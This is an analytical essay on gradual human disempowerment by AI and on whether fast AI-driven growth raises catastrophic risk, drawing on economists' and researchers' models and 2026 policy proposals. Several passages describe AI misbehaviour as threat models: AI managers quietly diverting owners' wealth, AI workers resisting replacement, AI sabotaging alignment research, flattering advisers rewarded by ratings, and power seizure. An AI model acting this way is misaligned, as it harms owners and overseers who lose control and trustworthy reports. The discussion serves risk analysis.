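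In the example, such a tax makes a large difference. Suppose humans own none of the AI-run companies, but a government takes half of those companies' gains each year and gives it to humans, who save it at a 5% return. The human share is about 79% after ten years and never falls below 52%. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the government has to keep collecting the tax for people's benefit after it no longer needs their work.

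Davidson asks how AI systems would come to own capital. One possible answer is that people would give them property deliberately. Salib and Goldstein propose this to make peace between humans and AIs more attractive than war. A policy meant to protect people's contracts could therefore make the first version of the example possible.

Owning the wrong kind of capital can have a similar effect. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the industrial revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Today anyone with savings can buy shares in many of the companies that build AI, so the aristocrats' mistake should be easier to avoid, but most people in the world own no shares.

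Legal ownership also has to bring real control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge considers a future in which people contribute almost nothing to the economy and live off the AI systems they own. He accepts that this is possible, and calls it perhaps the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human perspective, but he does not think ownership will be enough to prevent disempowerment. Suppose humans own everything at first, and each year the AI systems that manage their property divert 5% of it to other purposes. If all wealth grows at the same rate, the human share falls to 60% after ten years and 10% after 45. Christiano's investors are in this position, because they still have their shares but cannot tell whether anyone follows their instructions.

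### Honest advisers

Owners could catch such managers if they had advisers they could trust, and Davidson thinks they would have them if developers solve alignment. A few dozen people control the leading governments and AI companies, and he asks why they would compete so hard that they all lost power. Truthful AI advisers could warn these people in time. The group is small enough to reach an agreement, and its members would deal with one another repeatedly, so each would have a reason to keep it.

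He does think the process could take power away from nearly everybody else. When governments no longer need their citizens' work, power may pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials without any of them planning it. But he guesses that AI is about ten times more likely to cause extreme concentration of power or a misalignment catastrophe than aligned AI is to leave *all* humans powerless. He therefore finds gradual disempowerment useful for thinking about those two dangers, but doubts that it is an important risk of its own. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* treats it as a separate problem, because people could lose power, and even die out, after developers had prevented AI systems from scheming against them. The difference between these views may hardly matter to people outside the few dozen.

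Davidson also objects to the assumption that handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve their interests better than they do. He compares human insistence on making the big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. The comparison works only while someone can replace a bad guardian, as a court can for a child, and a child also eventually grows up.

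Because the process is slow, Davidson expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to have powerful AI to help them respond. Christiano is less hopeful about waiting. In a 2021 AXRP interview, he imagined a world where people had delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers. Nobody could do without those workers, who could easily stop anyone from replacing them. Almost everyone active in that world, meaning mostly the AI workers, would also oppose going back.

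Davidson has another reason to doubt that the process would last long enough to leave everyone powerless. The process requires AI systems that fail to represent people's interests properly but are not plotting against them, and he thinks this condition would be temporary. Over several years, he expects people to set millions of such systems to work on alignment. If the systems are good enough to make progress, they should produce better ones, which make more progress. If they sabotage the work, people instead face the familiar danger of AI that seeks power.

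This assumes that people want more truthful AI, and in his notes Davidson describes a world where they don't. About twenty leading companies compete in several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for particular customers. Most customers prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over their neighbours. Some people still want truthful AI and can buy it, but others deny that it is more truthful and take this group's warnings as an attack on their status. A sensible minority stays invested and keeps some influence, but it shrinks. Davidson found this version more convincing than he expected.

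*Who's in Charge?* (2026) offers some evidence about what customers prefer. It analyses 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that might lead users to a distorted view of reality, to value judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. It does not count deference alone as harmful, since following good advice can be sensible. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm. Companies that train their models to earn high ratings may therefore produce advisers that people like more but have less reason to trust. However, severe cases are far too rare to suggest that society as a whole has a distorted view of reality.

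People might lose influence even if their AI advisers are perfectly loyal. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects gradual disempowerment by default, even with each AI doing what its own user wants, because users will voluntarily give their AI systems more and more power. Whether he is right depends on how easily people can agree to stop. Davidson's few dozen leaders might manage it, but millions of firms would need a government to enforce the agreement.

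### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks stories of this kind leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička objects that both arguments focus on feedback that makes matters worse and barely consider feedback in the other direction, such as organised opposition, so the society they describe slides towards catastrophe without a serious fight. He borrows a comparison from the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

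This is a good objection to treating the outcome as settled. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people are in danger, because opposition needs a source of strength. A strike, for example, hurts an employer who needs workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the usual means of resistance weaken as AI takes over more work, so people would have to use them early, when the evidence would be least clear and incomes might still be rising.

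Jedlička also thinks that resistance could cause a sudden break in society even if AI itself improves smoothly. People who expect superintelligence might panic, revolt or go to war before it exists, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity".

### Labour's share of income

If AI were already making human work less necessary, workers' share of income should fall. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the country's total income from production. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half. Mother Jones' *It's a bad time to be an American worker* (2026)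 reports that a different official measure stood at 52.8%, also the lowest on record.

But the longer series in FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income* suggests that AI did not cause most of the fall. Workers received 58.4% in 1970 and 51.7% in 2022. About three-quarters of the fall since 1970 happened before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. In 1929, long before AI, the share was 49.5%, slightly below the latest figure.

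Economists quoted in the Journal article also mention cheaper computers, imports, weaker unions and lower taxes on capital. Part of the decline comes from statisticians counting much of what partners in law firms and hedge funds earn as profit. AI may still have contributed recently. Technology companies earn a growing share of all profits, largely because of spending on AI, and they employ few people. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about six times as much as Walmart last year with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

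Long (2026) argues in *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* that a lower share for workers does not prove that shareholders have gained at their expense. Between early 2015 and early 2026, US wages and salaries grew by 68%, while dividends and interest grew by 52%. Profits that companies kept for investment grew by 168%. Long counts this in the companies' favour, but shareholders own those profits too and can benefit through a higher share price.

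None of these figures measures human influence directly. The 50.4% that did not go to workers as pay went to companies, landlords, lenders and governments, and no AI system owned any of it. If everyone in a country stopped working and lived on dividends, the labour share would be zero, but people might still control everything. A fall in the share of income that people control in any capacity would be the warning sign, but nobody publishes that figure.

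Workers can still push back through politics. According to the Journal article, anger over the cost of living contributed to large Democratic wins in the 2026 midterm elections. Jason Draho, an investment strategist at the bank UBS, expects politics to limit how much further the share can fall. Such political pressure is the kind of opposing feedback Jedlička finds missing, but it works only while politicians need votes.

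### The case for accepting displacement

Hanson expects machines to displace people eventually, but he does not think this should alarm anyone, because he counts the machines as our descendants. He recommends that people who live through the change take ordinary precautions, such as saving, buying shares, and taking out insurance that pays if machines take most jobs.

Fast growth strengthens this advice. If capital doubles every year, $10,000 grows to about $10 million in ten years, compared with about $16,000 at 5% a year. An insurer that held such fast-growing capital could support many people who had lost their jobs, and even a small personal stake would be enough for a comfortable life. But people who live paycheck to paycheck can't afford the stake or the premium, so someone else would have to pay for them. The plan also works only if the law still protects the savings of people whom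 nobody needs, so Chalmers's doubt about contracts applies here too.

People living off savings would also have little influence. Hanson can answer that our ancestors have no influence over us either, and that we do not consider this a disaster. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Barnett noted that groups often lose relative power when economies grow, as the aristocracy did in the industrial revolution, and that people do not generally regret this. He asked whether a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view.

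The aristocracy's decline seems acceptable partly because the people who gained from it mattered as much as the aristocrats did. Barnett's argument therefore works only if the lives or achievements of AI systems also have value. A smaller share for humans might be fair if these systems are conscious and flourish. But if they feel nothing and only increase the profits of companies that no longer serve anyone, nobody benefits from humans' loss, and impartiality would be a strange reason to accept it.

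### AI, growth or dependence

Gradual disempowerment could happen without growth. If machines took over every job and made exactly as much as people had produced, wages would still disappear, and governments would no longer need their citizens' taxes or obedience. Growth could also be very fast without disempowering anyone, if firms still needed human workers or if people owned the machines and could direct them.

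The worry is therefore mainly that people will be less safe if they still depend on institutions that no longer depend on them. Oil revenue has already made some governments less dependent on their citizens, but only for taxes, whereas AI could replace workers, soldiers, officials and writers within the same few decades.

Faster growth leaves people less time to respond. In the ownership example, the human share falls to 80% in five years if the AI-run companies double annually. If those companies grow by 10% a year, the fall to 80% takes about 70 years, and people who notice the problem then have about another 70 before their share reaches 14%.

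## Is fast growth itself the danger?

Having less time to respond is a problem only if people don't also respond faster. Hanson made this point at the end of his challenge to Chalmers, writing that "it is relative rates of speedup that will matter the most." Anyone who thinks speed is harmful in itself, whoever causes it, therefore has to name something important that will not speed up.

### A century in a decade

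Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to bring about a century's worth of new technology in less than ten years. They agree with Hanson that speeding everything up equally would not change the course of history, but they argue that human thought and institutions would not keep pace. People cannot learn or deliberate ten times faster, and elections and terms of office follow fixed schedules. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the result to living through the years from 1925 to 2025 with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

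They also replay that century at ten times its real speed. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." No machine in this scenario has goals of its own, and no country overpowers the rest, so the danger does not depend on foom or misaligned AI.

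The forecast also doesn't depend on AI improving its own software at an accelerating rate. Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the point where AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers. In their model, a century of progress in the next decade requires total research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. Their conservative scenario assumes that the computing power used to train AI has stopped growing and that there is no software feedback loop. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, because the computing power that runs AI doubles and better algorithms multiply research effort by a further 2.5. Over ten years, research effort grows ten-million-fold.

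Research also needs laboratories and slow experiments, so Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the required increase to 10,000-fold, which their scenario still easily exceeds. This adjustment is a guess, and it may be far too small for fields such as drug development. They reply that mathematics, computer science and other fields that depend less on experiments could advance enough to raise the average. They may be right, but new ways to attack computer networks could then arrive long before new medicines.

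Some of the dangers they list are new weapons. They calculate that one insect-sized armed drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. Even a defensive invention can be dangerous, since a country about to complete a reliable missile shield gives its rivals a reason to strike before the shield is ready. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two countries could therefore both expect to win a war, and each could fear that the other was about to pull ahead. Faster weapons would also leave leaders less time in a crisis, which might tempt some to let AI decide whether to launch.

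People could also use AI to seize power. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover would be easier for AI systems with help from people who already have money, public office or soldiers. A more advanced AI might later give good advice on sharing power, but by then the people controlling it might not want that advice.

Fast change also gives rivals less time to make certain agreements. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, two countries might both prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's wealth to a one-in-five chance of all of it. Once one of them has won, it has little reason to share. Some early choices may also last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly sixty years, and the next one may determine who can claim resources worth far more than everything on Earth.

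Moorhouse and MacAskill say they are not arguing that such rapid progress would be worse than progress at the usual pace, but they do expect it to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Both positions can hold because the same progress would take a decade instead of a century, so the higher yearly risk would last for fewer years.

### The arithmetic of haste

Suppose each of the next hundred inventions has a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation. The chance of surviving all of them is 0.999 to the power 100, or 90.5%, so the total risk is 9.5%. That risk is the same whether inventors produce one invention a year or ten.

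Now suppose that the danger comes from existing weapons, which carry a 0.1% risk each year, and that the hundredth invention will make them harmless. If the inventions take a century, the total risk is again 9.5%. If they take a decade, it is 1%, so inventing faster lowers the risk. But if the last invention doesn't work, another ninety years at the same annual risk bring the total back to 9.5%.

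Faster invention raises the total risk when safety work takes a fixed number of years. Suppose a hundred inventions are coming, and each carries a 0.1% risk until governments have built an inspection system, which cuts the risk to 0.01%. Training the inspectors and winning the public's trust takes twenty years, however fast inventions arrive. At one invention a year, twenty arrive before the system is ready and eighty afterwards, for a total risk of about 2.8%. At ten a year, all hundred arrive before it is ready, and the total risk is about 10%.

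| Source of danger | One invention a year for a century | Ten a year for a decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% for each invention | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% for each year, until the last invention | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% for each invention, falling to 0.01% after 20 years of safety work | 2.8% | 9.5% |

A fast decade can be more dangerous per year than a slow century and still be safer overall. If the annual risk in the second row were five times as high during the fast decade, the total would be 4.9%, about half the risk of the slow century.

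### Growth that pays for its own safety

Economists have worked out more general versions of these cases. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world like the one in the second row, where the risk in any year depends only on how advanced technology is. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain eventually, however fast technology advances. If it does fall, moving faster through the dangerous levels of technology makes survival more likely. Stopping at a level where there is any risk also leads to catastrophe eventually in this model, because the risk then stays constant. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine returning the world to the technology of 1924. Each year might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

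The model gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add one, which is that richer societies will pay more for safety. They write the yearly risk *h* as:

*h* = *cA*<sup>*a*</sup>*x*<sup>*b*</sup>

Here *A* is the level of technology, *c* is a constant, and *x* is the share of possible consumption that people enjoy. They give up the rest to pay for safety or to obey bans on risky products. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive, so technology raises the risk and giving up consumption lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that *b* is larger than *a*, so if technology advanced while people kept their consumption constant, the risk would fall.

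A poor society in this model consumes everything it can, and its risk rises. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of their consumption to reduce the risk. The risk then peaks and declines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries develop. Survival is possible only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough as people get richer.

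In the paper's worked example, technology grows by 2% a year, the present risk is 0.1% a year, and civilisation has a 65% chance of lasting indefinitely. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance to about 65.7%. So even in a model where faster growth makes survival more likely, skipping a decade of risk improves the odds by less than one percentage point.

Charles Jones's 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma* is closer to the first row of the table. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe it, each proportional advance in AI carries the same risk however quickly it comes, just as the risk in Russian roulette depends only on the number of shots. Jones asks how far society should go in exchange for higher incomes. If extra consumption quickly loses its value, the best policy is to stop at some level of technology, but how fast society gets there does not affect the total risk.

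Trammell and Aschenbrenner turn this into a special case by letting the yearly risk rise with the speed of progress raised to a power *z*, which is 1 in Jones's model. If *z* is 1.5, developing the hundred inventions ten times faster raises the total risk from 9.5% to 27%, perhaps because several accidents at once overwhelm the people who have to deal with them. If *z* is 0.5, the total falls to 3.1%, which could happen if one precaution covers many experiments, as when a city tests its wastewater for any new disease. Precautions that every laboratory has to buy for itself don't have this effect. Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends on whether *z* is above or below 1, which the theory does not determine.

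In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of growth is "typically positive and may easily be high." 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog, takes the paper to show that people cannot remove risk by waiting and have to outrun it. But according to one of the passages it quotes, the safest rate can be finite, though still above zero, if danger rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiment. A rate above zero could be as low as one per cent a year, so the result does not by itself support an economy that doubles every three months.

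The model has also changed in response to criticism. In a paper outlined in *Summary* (Harris, 2023), Thorstad objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, whereas the original model attributed risk to consumption. The formula above makes technology itself a source of risk, which largely answers the objection.

Another criticism, from a 2019 discussion of the original version on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, is harder to answer. One participant argued that countries may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Growing richer would therefore not necessarily make them more cautious. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their strongest results assume governments balance safety against consumption sensibly, and that bad enough policy could reverse those results.

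In their example, safety measures improve with the square of time, whatever inventors do, while the danger from technology grows with the square root of time. Civilisation then has about a 14% chance of lasting forever. If someone speeds up technology so that its danger grows in proportion to time or faster, the chance drops to zero, because safety measures don't speed up with it.

### Whether defences keep up

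Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for haste applies when dangerous and protective technologies speed up together. But Ord thinks AI that improves AI would probably speed up AI's abilities more than safety research, deliberation within companies or society's understanding of what was happening. Each new model would also be a bigger step beyond the last, so people would have less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems.

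Ord cites Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, for this argument. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt make a more modest claim, that the order in which dangerous and protective abilities arrive can matter a great deal and that small changes in timing can reverse that order.

Suppose that at today's pace, a system for detecting new viruses will be ready in 24 months, and a tool that lets amateurs design them will appear in 30. If everything speeds up tenfold, the detector still comes first, but its lead shrinks from six months to 18 days. If the design tool arrives ten times sooner but the detector only twice as soon, the tool appears in month 3 and the detector in month 12. That leaves the world without this defence for nine months, whereas at today's pace the detector would have been ready before the tool.

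There are good reasons to expect this kind of imbalance. An attacker can use a new method as soon as it works once, while defenders often have to install protection in thousands of places, train people to use it and find the money. Researchers working on AI's abilities also have clear test scores to improve, while it is harder to measure whether a system will remain trustworthy. But the imbalance varies. AI can find and repair software flaws quickly, for instance, so defenders who can update their systems within hours may gain as much as attackers.

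Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend speeding up the defences. Researchers could collect data for automating safety work, and AI companies could reserve computing power for it. One group can do this without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement. They admit that the gain may be only weeks or months for profitable or fashionable products, which companies will build soon anyway. But when progress is very fast, a few weeks might be enough to get a defence ready before the danger it addresses arrives.

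Growth creates a few dangers regardless of what drives it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats the mounting side effects of growth as a separate route to catastrophe, even in an economy that people still control. Waste heat is the simplest example. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if nuclear fusion produced half as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. People now use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, so reaching that level would take a 5,000-fold increase, or a little over twelve doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, this would take about 180 years with a doubling time of 15 years, but only about three years with a doubling time of three months.

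The heat would be the same in both cases, regardless of who owned the power stations or what any AI wanted. But a government with 180 years to respond could negotiate limits or move industry into space, while one with three years might still be arguing about the measurements. This is about as pure a case as one can find of fast growth being dangerous in itself, and even here the danger arises because politics has not sped up along with industry.

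### What the 2026 proposals would slow

People who tried to slow things down in 2026 focused on AI development, not on growth in general. About 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reproduces in full. They included Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders and chief scientists from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They warned that AI research done by AI could make AI's abilities grow faster than people can understand or control. Because no company or country wants to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and legal means of setting a deliberate pace, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

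Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's November 2026 article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Ord mentions milder rules, such as limiting how much AI's abilities may increase each month or requiring pauses when they reach certain levels.

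A ban on recursive self-improvement might do little to prevent fast growth. Moorhouse and MacAskill's conservative scenario assumes no software feedback loop, so a century of progress might still follow within a decade if human engineers eventually built AI that could do most research. AI systems could design new materials, drugs and weapons without breaking the ban. Even if developers then froze their best models and only ran more copies, doubling computing power every year would increase research effort about 1,000-fold in ten years. That is more than the 600-fold increase that Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model requires for a century of progress in a decade, but less than the 10,000-fold increase they adopt after allowing for slow experiments.

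The Sanders and Casar bill would be more likely to prevent such growth, because it could stop developers from building the AI that growth would depend on. Whether that counts against the bill depends on what else it would stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner support measures that target particular risks well without much slowing technological progress in general. A pause on advanced AI could meet that test while AI contributes little to growth. If AI research came to drive most progress in medicine, energy and other fields, the same pause would slow nearly all of that progress. AI policy is therefore easiest to keep separate from growth policy early on, though the danger is also hardest to demonstrate then.

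Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as AI doing AI research. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. By that count, agents already did about three-quarters of the work, which is more than half. But OpenAI describes its present system as an "automated research intern" that works under human direction, and does not expect a fully automated researcher until March 2028. A law based on days worked would therefore apply now, possibly years before one that required AI to work independently.

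### The price of slowing down

Slower progress prolongs the dangers and hardships that new technology would have ended. If nuclear weapons and other existing threats carry a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year, and only much better technology will remove that risk, a ten-year pause adds about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. If survival is all that matters, the pause is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. With an existing risk of 0.5% a year, the pause would have to lower the risk from AI by about five points. During the pause, people would also have lower incomes and lack cures that might have saved them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a century of technological progress to more than double the average income.

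A pause that covers only AI software could make later progress more abrupt. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year. If a law stopped software work for two years while chipmakers carried on, developers would restart with about six times as much computing power. Pausing chip production too would avoid this build-up, but it would need the cooperation of more companies and countries. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that starting an intelligence explosion earlier might make it more gradual, because better algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. An earlier start would also bring the dangers forward, so it helps only if people use the slower pace to prepare.

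If one country slows down alone, less careful rivals may overtake it. Rendall and colleagues still think the United States should put safety ahead of racing, partly because they see little sign so far that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a country well ahead of the others could slow down during the most dangerous period without being overtaken, and could promise to share the benefits so that its rivals had less reason to race. The rivals would need a way to check that it was keeping its word. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt hope that AI systems could act as arms inspectors that both sides trust not to leak secrets. Some of the tools for pacing AI may therefore depend on further progress in AI.
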